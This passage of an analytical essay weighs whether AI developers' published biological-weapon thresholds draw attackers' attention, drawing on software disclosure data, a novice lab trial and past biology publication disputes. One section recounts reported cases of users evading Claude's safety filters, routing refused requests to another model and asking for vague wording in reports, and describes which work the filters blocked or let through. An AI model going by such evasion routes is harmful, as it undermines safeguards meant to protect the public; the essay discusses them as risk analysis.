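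The same database suggests that lone actors are the most likely to act on an idea they come across in the news. They don't need anyone's agreement and have no supporters to lose. Lone actors who pursued a biological weapon released something in 31% of cases, compared with 19% for formal organisations. They mostly used unsophisticated agents, and none of the cases was a successful mass-casualty attack with a contagious disease.

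### Attacks on software can be counted

Computer security has much better data, because computers record millions of attacks and the dates when flaws were disclosed are public. The classic study is *Before We Knew It* (2012) by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, then at Symantec. They searched records from 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited known flaws, and checked whether any had appeared before the flaw was disclosed. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which were not previously known to have been attacked before disclosure. These early attacks lasted ten months on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between two and 100,000.

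Attention is one cause of the rise in attacks after a flaw is disclosed, but much of the rise has other causes, and Bilge and Dumitras's data cannot isolate the effect of attention. An attacker with a secret method has a reason to use it sparingly, because each use risks revealing it. Once the flaw is public, that reason disappears, and attackers rush to use the method before everyone installs the fix. Disclosure also tends to bring working attack code that others can copy. In addition, Bilge and Dumitras probably undercounted attacks during the period of secrecy, because they could find only those whose files somebody later recognised as malicious.

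The study is old, and attackers have become much faster since. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, calculated that the average time between the release of a fix and the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, counted 884 that first came under known attack in 2025. Attackers had used about 29% of them on or before the day the flaw was published, up from about 24% in 2024.

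The VulnCheck figures are evidence against the simple view that warnings lead attackers to flaws. An announcement cannot have led an attacker to a flaw they were already exploiting, though it may have drawn in others. Jay Jacobs and colleagues found that attackers had exploited only about 5% of some 76,000 flaws published between 2009 and 2018. A flaw on such a long list is public but draws very little attention, much like one of the 782 plots in Schneier's contest. CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms*, a July 2026 article mainly about weaknesses that an AI model had found in cryptography, mentions a report's finding that the threat across the internet had not materially changed despite a surge in newly discovered bugs.

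### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Occasionally, though, attention settles on one or two flaws. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that underpins about 70% of websites, were preparing to fix two flaws found with the help of AI. The flaws could let an outsider run malicious code on a server without logging in. The maintainers planned to announce the flaws and the fixes together on 21 October, but Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that word got out a day early. The pair soon had a catchy name, PHP2Shell.

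For most of a day, then, the public knew that PHP had a serious flaw, but nobody could install a fix. Some owners took their websites down. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects advice from that day, including a security firm's warning that readers would find sites in maintenance mode and should consider taking their own services offline. Japanese banks did so, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The emergency fixes arrived as planned at 14:00 UTC on 21 October.

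Someone knew about the flaws before they were publicised. Amazon found an attempt to exploit them from 17 October, four days before the fix and before the news broke. Security firms run decoy servers, which look vulnerable and record whoever attacks them. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the first suspicious request reached the company's decoys about 16 hours before the fix. Mass activity started shortly after the fixes came out, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026).

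By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the PHP bug, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had yet worked. Dozens of experts told Greig (2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*) that most of the attack code in circulation worked only under ideal laboratory conditions. Some of the attempts came from botnets, networks of hijacked machines whose operators can add an attack on a new flaw with almost no effort.

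By 26 October a laboratory in Delft had logged more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, with the busiest hour that same morning. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the first solid successes, which were 35 break-ins on decoys that the researcher Adel Karimi had set up to favour the attacker. There were no confirmed public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation. Two large security companies, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos, had each withdrawn an earlier report of one.

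Real victims appeared a few days later. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reported on 29 October that the firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, described a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese group. The attackers had begun with a list of about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed it to 240 and broken into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. In 22 they left a way back in and did nothing more. They concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation linked to the US government. Dream believed the group had written its own attack code for that make of firewall.

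Publicity thus led to far more attempts, but few succeeded, mostly those by people with skill and patience. Dream's attackers may have taken the idea from the news or may already have had it. They acted two or three days after the announcement, which is consistent with their getting it from the news but doesn't prove it.

It is harder to judge whether the alarm was worth raising. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. One explanation for the small toll is that the flaws were hard to exploit, as Germany's cybersecurity agency found. But the chief executive of the security firm Trail of Bits said the firm had built an attack that worked on ordinary servers, which weakens that explanation. The firm chose not to release the attack. Another explanation is that the alarm led administrators to install the fix within hours, when they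 would normally have taken weeks. If so, the publicity prompted millions of attempted attacks but also caused most of them to fail.

### Why software is an imperfect guide to biology

PHP's maintainers could send a patch to servers worldwide the day after the leak, but many servers were running versions too old to receive it. One executive quoted by SC Media UK expected new ways of exploiting the flaws to surface for many months. The closest biological equivalent of a patch is a vaccine. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months to reach the public, which was extraordinarily fast, and in March 2022 more than 20% of Americans were still unwilling to get one. A warning about a biological weakness therefore gives attackers a much longer head start than a warning about a software flaw, if they can exploit the weakness.

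People seeking biological weapons usually can't act on a warning as readily as botnet operators can, because each attempt takes far more time, money and risk. A botnet operator can send thousands of requests in an hour, lose nothing when they fail, and adjust the code for the next batch. Even a faint suggestion is therefore worth trying, and decoy servers record attacks soon after a weakness is publicised. Rauf Ahmed travelled to Europe, came back without the strain he wanted, and lost his position the next year. The anthrax hoaxes were much more like the botnet requests than like al-Qaeda's laboratory, because a hoax takes little effort. To lead to an actual biological weapon, a warning has to persuade someone to commit to years of expensive and dangerous work.

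Software disclosures also reveal more than the existence of a danger. Once a fix is released, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what the programmers changed. Within days of the PHP announcement, people were trading attack code. The jump in attacks after a disclosure therefore reflects both attention and detailed instructions, and it probably overstates the effect of attention alone, even for software. The closest software equivalent to an AI threshold would be a company saying that it worries about web servers, and none of these figures measures the effect of such a vague warning.

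## Are the capabilities in AI thresholds already well known?

A company reveals little by saying it worries about biological weapons, because governments, historians and journalists named the danger long ago, usually in more detail. If an attacker could learn everything in a threshold from a public library, deleting the threshold would not protect anyone.

The US government publishes a list of dozens of agents and toxins that laboratories may handle only under federal controls, with the most dangerous in a top tier. The Australia Group, an informal group of more than 40 governments, publishes lists of the organisms and equipment whose export its members control. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet Union's biological weapons organisation, went to the United States in 1992 and described the organisation's work in a 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*. These sources all name organisms, which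 the published AI thresholds do not.

The worry about AI in particular is no longer new either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large biological attack. By September 2026 such warnings were routine news. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reported a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that the information used to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". A week later, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) summarised academic researchers' list of dangerous tasks that current biological models can perform. That list is more specific than the companies' thresholds, and it appeared on a news site with a large general readership. Think tanks are equally open about the risk. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen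 U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* names AI design tools as a possible route to new pathogens and identifies two "choke points" where governments could intervene.

### What the June 2026 appeal named

On 4 June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates, former security officials and executives of DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter to American legislators. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, published the text in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories want a law requiring DNA manufacturers to check orders for dangerous sequences, confirm that customers are legitimate and keep records.

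They name no pathogen and no careless manufacturer. On AI, they say systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about lab procedures in the virologists' own fields. They see "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode, but call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed".

The most specific weakness the signatories identify in the letter is the ordering of synthetic DNA, a point in the supply chain where they say a bad actor could do outsized harm. This weakness was also already known. Manufacturers formed a consortium to guard against misuse in 2009, and Bakerlee and Alexanian mention that journalists ordered fragments of a viral genome in 2006. The signatories add that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

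The press coverage was less careful, which shows that even a careful author cannot control how others repeat a warning. In the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Fortune* story, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026), the executives warn that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons". Euronews' *Tech giants warn AI safety gaps could hand bioweapons to bad actors* (2026) presented an appeal about DNA orders as one about failings in AI. Someone who saw only the headlines would have learned nothing new about DNA manufacturers, but might have concluded that biological weapons were now easy to make, which the signatories had not said. Al-Zawahiri got the same impression from American warnings in the 1990s.

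### What Anthropic saw on its own platform

If people already want AI help with dangerous biology, a company can hardly give them the idea by publishing a threshold. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, provides some evidence on this. It describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before.

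In the first case, in May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous, and planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had set it up so that a competitor's model received the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

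In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu over several weeks. Filters on the stronger models limited this work to Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company judged that the help was mainly clerical. In the third, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. This took about an hour. The last two researchers were redesigning toxins, largely for medical purposes. One of them told Claude to keep the identity of the agents vague in progress reports. The filters let most of the toxin work through by design, because Anthropic built them to stop novices from making known weapons.

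From these observations, Anthropic inferred that scientists linked to "state actors of concern" want American models, evade its controls to get them, and often know that their work could be misused. It did not infer that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic calls the people involved working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

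The evasion is weak evidence of bad intent, because a scientist in a country where Anthropic offers no service has to evade its controls to use Claude for anything, including a cancer study. The instruction to keep the agents vague is harder to explain innocently, though researchers also hide details from rivals. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* left out these doubts and said that scientists had used the models "to develop biological weapons".

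The five cases are good evidence that trained researchers already want AI help with work that could be turned to harm. These researchers would learn nothing about their own field from a threshold. But the cases provide almost no evidence about terrorists or lone beginners, the main concern of the known-weapons threshold. Anthropic's 30-day search covered state institutions, so it was unlikely to find either group.

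Anthropic may also have revealed more in these case studies than in any threshold. It said it was withholding the specific biological agents, yet it named the virus or group of viruses in the first three cases. It said which kinds of work its filters had blocked and which they had let through. That would interest someone trying to get past the filters much more than a sentence about "basic technical backgrounds".

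### Known to whom?

"Already known" can mean several things. Specialists may know a fact that the public has never heard. The public may have heard of a danger without knowing whether it is feasible. An attacker may know that something is feasible but not think of it when choosing what to do.

| Claim | Do specialists know it? | Has the public heard it? | Do people know it is feasible? | Is it in attackers' minds? |
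|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germs can serve as weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes for states; terrorists have mostly failed | Sometimes, as with al-Qaeda |
| AI could help a beginner make a known weapon | Yes | Yes, from years of headlines | Experts disagree about how much it helps | Hardly any evidence |
| AI could help a skilled team invent a new weapon | Yes | Less widely | Not established; Anthropic has judged its newest model to be below this threshold | Hardly any evidence |

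The lists, memoirs and headlines settle the first two columns. They provide less evidence about feasibility and very little about the last column, where an attention hazard would arise. For example, al-Zawahiri had surely heard of germ warfare before American officials' warnings drew his attention to it.

The argument from familiarity is also partly circular, since companies and officials helped make these dangers well known by repeatedly naming them. By May 2025, six developers had published nearly the same biological threshold, so a seventh would add very little. But the first may have added more, and so might a company that names a new capability.

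A trusted organisation can help attackers even when every fact it mentions is already public. Suppose the scientific literature contains 200 suggestions for making a weapon easier to build, and only four would work. An attacker who picks one at random has a 2% chance of choosing one that works. If a respected laboratory then tests the suggestions and names five that deserve urgent attention, three of which would work, the attacker's chance rises to 60% when picking from those five. Part of that gain comes from drawing attention to the five suggestions, and part comes from the laboratory's judgement, which was not previously public.

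The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the level of detail matters. If the laboratory had said only that it was most worried about biology, and 120 of the suggestions were biological, including three of the good ones, the attacker's chance would have risen from 2% to 2.5%. AI thresholds are much closer to this broader kind of statement.

Readers could also learn different things from thresholds for known and new weapons. States have already built the known weapons, so it is on record that they are feasible, and the threshold adds only the idea that a beginner might build one with AI. For a new weapon, there is no official list or past programme to study. Readers would still learn little from the threshold's wording, since it names no weapon. They would learn more from an announcement that a model had crossed the threshold, because well-funded groups would then know that a tool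 for inventing such weapons exists, which they could not learn from the historical record.

### A list of topics that seem safe to discuss

Bakerlee and Alexanian listed examples that newcomers to biosecurity could discuss without much fear, and had experienced colleagues check the list. It includes the American and Australia Group lists, the organisms that states developed as weapons in the twentieth century, and the fact that laboratory accidents are fairly common. It also includes one of the two papers behind the 2012 bird flu dispute, even though some people had wanted to keep its result out of print.

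Newcomers can discuss several of the listed topics in general terms, but not the details that would help someone act on them. They can talk about an imaginary virus that kills 99% of the people it infects and spreads as easily as measles, but they should not speculate about the biology that would make this possible. They can mention that some DNA manufacturers fail to screen their orders, but a list of those manufacturers would be hazardous. They can discuss the idea of a weapon aimed at one person's genes, but not the mechanism.

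For AI, Bakerlee and Alexanian distinguish new weapons from classic ones such as anthrax. For classic weapons, they accept even published methods of measuring what models can explain. By that standard, the thresholds for known weapons are clearly acceptable. Those for new weapons are less clearly acceptable because they concern an ability that Bakerlee and Alexanian would handle with care, though the thresholds describe this ability without giving any of the ideas it might produce.

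The list records the judgement of careful people, and nobody has tested whether discussing its entries is harmless. Bakerlee and Alexanian also wrote it for discussion groups, where a beginner who speculates about weapons does little to protect anyone. They were less worried about developers' published tests, which they considered fairly responsible as of March 2024. Those tests could lead directly to safer models and concentrated on known routes to harm. Developers have since written thresholds for new weapons as well.

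### Is it lack of awareness that holds attackers back?

Even if a threshold gave someone the idea of using biology, that person would still have to do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest trial so far of how well beginners do such work and whether AI helps them.

The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, these novices had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right supplies from an inventory that included useless ones. The researchers randomly assigned 76 novices to use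 only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

The trial found no significant benefit from AI on its main measure, which was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

For the question of attention, the combined figure matters more than the difference between the groups. Of the 153 participants, 144 did not finish, even though they all knew exactly what they were trying to make, which is far more than readers learn from any threshold. They also had a free laboratory, hourly pay and no police to worry about. For beginners in 2025, lack of skill was a much bigger obstacle than lack of an idea.

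Real attackers would face some difficulties that the novices did not, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. But they could also take longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings (which the trial forbade) or find a partner who knew the work.

The trial included nobody resembling a trained microbiologist, for whom tasks like these are routine. Such a person may well lack a reason or an idea rather than skill, so a warning could matter more. But trained microbiologists are the people most likely to have heard of the danger already. A warning might have the most influence on readers who have good laboratory skills from a neighbouring field and have never thought about weapons, but no trial has studied them.

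### What the trial can say about newer models

The headline result is less reassuring than it seems, even for mid-2025. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In that group, 69% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

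Over the eight weeks, the novices with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. People who have not tried AI in a laboratory may therefore overestimate how much it helps, and a company's warning could encourage them to attempt something they cannot do.

The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Other studies suggest that models were already much more useful for work done on a computer. In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that allowed a comparison.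 Nearly 90% of participants had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. So beginners in 2025 seem to have been held back mostly by the hands-on work and by not knowing what to ask.

Automation could remove some of the hands-on work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that major AI companies use, includes tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading models match or exceed experts on them. In a real laboratory, one model from 2025 wrote and ran instructions for a robot, which assembled DNA correctly. Hong's novices had no such robot, and most lone attackers wouldn't either, but the demonstration makes it risky to assume that beginners' poor lab skills will always limit what they can do.

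Anthropic's September 2026 judgement about helping people with basic training shows that its position has changed since the trial. No published trial has tested that judgement with beginners at a laboratory bench. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from the same month, still relies on the 153-person trial for its evidence on novices' laboratory work, and calls the evidence mixed. It also cites work showing that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. A beginner might still fail with accurate guidance, but this finding is a reason not to assume that the 2025 result still holds.

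One of the trial's organisers, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), proposed running such trials every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out during it. He considers getting skilled staff a bigger obstacle than getting money. He also argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since safeguards and trials both take months to prepare.

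The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat trial showed a fivefold benefit from AI. At five times the internet group's completion rate, about a third of beginners would finish the core tasks. The forecasters may have expected only a doubling because much of the existing risk comes from people who already have the skills, and because a beginner who can do the laboratory work still has to want to cause an outbreak.

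## What did biology's disputes over publication show?

Biologists, journal editors and government officials have argued repeatedly over whether to publish research that might help an attacker, and they usually gave their reasons in public. Five of their disputes, from 2005 to 2025, are the nearest thing to a record of what happens when a respected institution names a biological danger. Most objectors worried about revealing methods, numbers and sequences, and some of them wanted the general warning to go out. Few worried mainly about drawing attention to the danger.

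### The milk paper of 2005

Lawrence Wein of Stanford University and his student Yifan Liu modelled what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin, a potent nerve poison, into the American milk supply. They calculated that a single attack could expose more than half a million people. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish their paper in late May 2005 but held it back when the US health department objected, as Check (2005) reported in *Bioterror paper gets online*.

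Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the department, called the paper a "road map for terrorists", according to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*. HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* quotes his objection that the paper gave very detailed information about weak points in the supply chain and about doses. It was late to object to the idea itself, because Wein set it out that same month in a New York Times op-ed, which CISAC, his Stanford research centre, summarised in *From "cow to consumer," milk supply needs better security, says Wein*.

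After meeting officials, the Academy published the paper on 28 June without substantive changes. Its president, Bruce Alberts, argued that terrorists would find nothing important in it that they could not already get from the web. He also saw "everything to be gained by alerting the public and state governments", because many food protection guidelines were voluntary. Alberts counted the benefit of drawing attention to the danger, but the only risk he considered was that of releasing new information. If publication could alert a state official to facts that were already online, it could alert an attacker to them too.

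Wein's better argument was that he had already tried a private warning. The previous autumn he had discussed the work with the health department, the White House, the Department of Homeland Security and the dairy industry. Another health official then asked for the paper, and Wein sent it but heard nothing back. He told Check that neither the industry nor the government had taken noticeable steps to protect food from deliberate attack, and that publication lets the public press officials who are slow to act.

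However, the government and the dairies had done more than he knew. In its talks with officials, the Academy learned that dairies had improved pasteurisation since the attacks of September 2001, so Alberts thought the country might be safer than the paper estimated. Because of the delay, readers got this correction along with the warning.

Some dairies responded to the paper by pasteurising milk at higher temperatures or for longer. A 2014 study, whose abstract Powell reproduces in *Responding to bioterror concerns by increasing milk pasteurization temperature*, found that listeria grew better in milk that had been heated more. This bacterium sometimes gets into milk after pasteurisation, and the researchers estimated that if every American dairy made the change, annual deaths from listeria in milk would rise from 18 to 670. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people and the extra heat would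 prevent all of those deaths. The change would still save lives on balance only if such an attack were expected more often than about once every 150 years.

Only some dairies switched to hotter pasteurisation, so the number of deaths would have been far lower. Still, a warning can distort defenders' priorities as well as attackers'. The National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* collects papers on the affair. In it, Clay Detlefsen of the dairy industry's trade association argued against disclosing such information, while Milton Leitenberg thought people had exaggerated the threat. If Leitenberg was right, publication risked little, but the hotter pasteurisation also guarded against only a minor threat. No botulinum attack on the American milk supply has become publicly known in the 21 years since.

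### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the US government created to advise on research with both beneficial and harmful uses, first met two days after the milk paper came out. Its hardest case came six years later and concerned H5N1 bird flu. By then the virus had caused 573 recorded human infections, 336 of them fatal, but it rarely spread from person to person.

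In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 contagious among ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him as calling the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

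That December the board asked both journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. It had never made such a request before, and it had no power to enforce one. The board wanted health officials everywhere to know that H5N1 might be able to start a pandemic, so in Bostrom's terms it accepted an idea hazard and tried to contain a data hazard.

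Many virologists objected. In *Scientists fight back in 'mutant flu' research row* (Ingham and Hautefeuille, 2011), John Oxford, a London virologist, called the request "pure censorship". Jean-Claude Manuguerra of the Pasteur Institute doubted that it would work, since scientists share results informally, and asked who would decide who could see the full data. Fouchier said that recreating the virus would take a large, highly skilled team and special facilities, and that publishing everything could save lives by showing how the virus becomes airborne.

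Manuguerra's question became the decisive practical problem. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported that the editors of both journals were waiting for the government to explain how genuine researchers would get the missing details. The security scholar John Steinbruner had proposed a system for sharing such details in 2007, but nobody had built it. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function*, American policy since 1985 had provided for open publication or classification and "nothing in between".

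In March 2012 the board reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority explained in the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that it no longer thought the papers would enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, because the mutations they described did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. It also thought the findings could help officials who monitor bird flu, and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation. But one member, Ken Berns, explained the decision more bluntly in *One Study, Two Paths*, saying that officials "couldn't make redaction work" because no agency was willing to distribute the details to the people who needed them.

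The six dissenters had read the same manuscript and concluded that it was "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted the benefit of publishing it, because existing surveillance could not spot a highly contagious strain before it spread. They also worried that health officials who concentrated on mutations from a laboratory might overlook the ones that mattered in nature.

Collins (2012), the director of the US National Institutes of Health, accepted the majority's advice in his *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*. Both papers had been published by that summer. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention then published an inventory of genetic changes in H5N1 that laboratories could check new samples against. This helped defenders, and it depended on the details in the papers. No deliberate release of such a virus has come to light since.

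### Did the row do more than the papers could?

The Scientist's *Bird Flu Research Reconsidered* quotes Michael Osterholm, who sat on the board, calling the studies the "two most famous unpublished manuscripts in modern science history". He did not think the details would help defenders much. In MDedge's *Controversy Over H5N1 Flu Continues*, he says the studies had already made their most important contribution to public health by alerting the world that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus.

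An attacker who had never considered flu as a weapon could have read in a newspaper in December 2011 that government advisers regarded a particular strain as terrifying and that two laboratories had made it more contagious. The two technical papers later added methods that few people could use. The dispute may therefore have spread the idea more widely than the papers would have on their own. *Fear gone viral* (Orent, 2012) described the public impression that scientists had "waved a red flag in front of terrorists", though Orent herself thought there was little cause for alarm.

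Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, reported in *More Spin than Science* (2013) that Google searches for H5N1 barely rose in early 2012. They stayed below their level of 2007 to 2009, and far below their peak in October 2005, when bird flu was spreading across Europe. News coverage increased for a while. These figures count against any claim that the dispute made the whole world think about weaponised flu. They are much less informative about a handful of capable people, whose interest, like al-Zawahiri's reading in 1999, would not show up in total search figures.

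The publicity began before the board made its request. Fouchier's remarks in Malta came three months earlier, and a paper about a deadly airborne virus would probably have made news anyway. Lewis and colleagues conclude that late attempts at secrecy tend to backfire, because attackers can learn from the public argument which approaches experts fear, and researchers who want notoriety gain it. They also point out that the threat came partly from nature. Publishing the details might help a terrorist, but suppressing them would make it harder to watch for a virus that was already killing people.

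### Horsepox and the proof that it could be done

David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta built a horsepox virus from pieces of DNA that a company had made to order. Horsepox does not cause disease in people, but it is related to smallpox, which vaccination had wiped out by 1980. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), Evans described the work at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016, the drug company Tonix issued a press release about it in March 2017, and *Science* covered the story that July. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018, ten months after the press release had made the result public.

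According to the Pandora Report (2024), a biodefence publication, Evans and Noyce said they did the work to show that someone could synthesise a virus of this family, to develop a cancer treatment, and to make a possible smallpox vaccine. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, examined the vaccine plan in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* and concluded that the plan had a weak scientific basis and an even weaker business case.

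Critics objected to the technical detail because the published methods might help someone recreate smallpox. Many also objected to the demonstration itself, which could encourage others to try, as in Bostrom's example of the atomic bomb. Noyce and Evans made the point themselves when they answered their critics in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, writing that their horsepox paper showed that "no viral pathogen is likely beyond the reach of synthetic biology". An AI threshold is a much weaker signal, because it indicates only that a model might one day help with something.

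The horsepox demonstration may have changed little. Other researchers had synthesised poliovirus in 2002 and the 1918 flu virus in 2005, so specialists could see that larger viruses would follow. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall argued in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that such experiments would still be technically challenging after publication, which would keep them out of reach of some attackers. Knowing that an expert virologist had succeeded would be of little use to those attackers.

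The demonstration could matter more to a state or well-funded group that had assumed smallpox was gone for good outside two official stores. Such a group might not read *PLOS One*, but it would read the news. Esvelt (2018) complained in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that the methods paper led journalists to spell out its implications, which spread the hazard efficiently. Every article condemning the paper, including Esvelt's, also brought those implications to more readers.

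The fear of imitation has some support, though the known repeat was by a company, not an attacker. Koblentz wrote a 2020 op-ed about the company, which had made another smallpox-like virus, and complained in the headline that nobody seemed to care. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reposted it as *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (2020). Some critics had expected such work, predicting that synthesis would become routine in legitimate laboratories and that more people would acquire the skills. If they are right, the harm from showing feasibility builds up slowly through respectable research, and a search for copycat terrorists would miss it.

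The case mainly gave defenders an argument for better screening of DNA orders. Esvelt made that argument, pointing out that the screening system in 2018 did not cover most companies that made DNA. Nobody has publicly reported an attempt to recreate smallpox using the paper.

### When the most optimistic party decides for everyone

Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether the horsepox paper was a case of the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named and described this problem. It arises when several well-meaning parties can each take an action that affects everybody, and each judges, perhaps wrongly, whether it would do more good than harm. If the action is in fact harmful, it will still happen if just one party overestimates its value and goes ahead, even if all the others hold back.

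In their model, each party sees the true value of an action plus a random error, and acts if the total is above zero. If each party has a chance *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* parties does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16%. The chance that somebody acts is then about 50% with four parties, 82% with ten and 99% with 25. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. Bakerlee and Alexanian similarly warn newcomers to biosecurity that even if 24 people keep a dangerous idea to themselves, the 25th can release it permanently.

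The horsepox paper went to at least three journals. If each had judged the danger independently, with the same 16% chance of error, there would have been about a 40% chance that at least one would accept a harmful paper. The two that declined may have had reasons other than the danger.

The model probably exaggerates the problem by treating each party's errors as independent. Virologists read the same literature and share many assumptions. If they all made exactly the same mistake, the chance of a harmful publication would stay at 16% however many of them there were. But the model also leaves out self-interest, since a scientist gains a publication while someone else deals with the consequences. The health department's spokesman made this complaint about the milk paper, saying that his department, not the Academy, would have to cope with any disaster.

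Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Parties can pool their evidence before anyone acts, although sharing dangerous information may itself spread the hazard. They can defer to a group decision. Or each party can set a higher bar for acting by asking how good the action would look if everyone else had already decided against it. In one version of the model, a party that knows of three others should act only if it estimates the action's value at above 1, whereas a lone decision-maker would act on any estimate above zero.

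The same reasoning applies in reverse when any one party can block an action. The most pessimistic party then decides for everyone, and useful warnings go unpublished. If the health department had held a veto in 2005, the milk paper would have been withheld because of one official's estimate. Giving many agencies a veto over research would replace a bias towards publishing with a bias against it.

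The unilateralist's curse matters most for AI thresholds before anyone has named a capability, because the first developer to name it makes that choice for all the others.

### Mirror bacteria, a danger nobody had built

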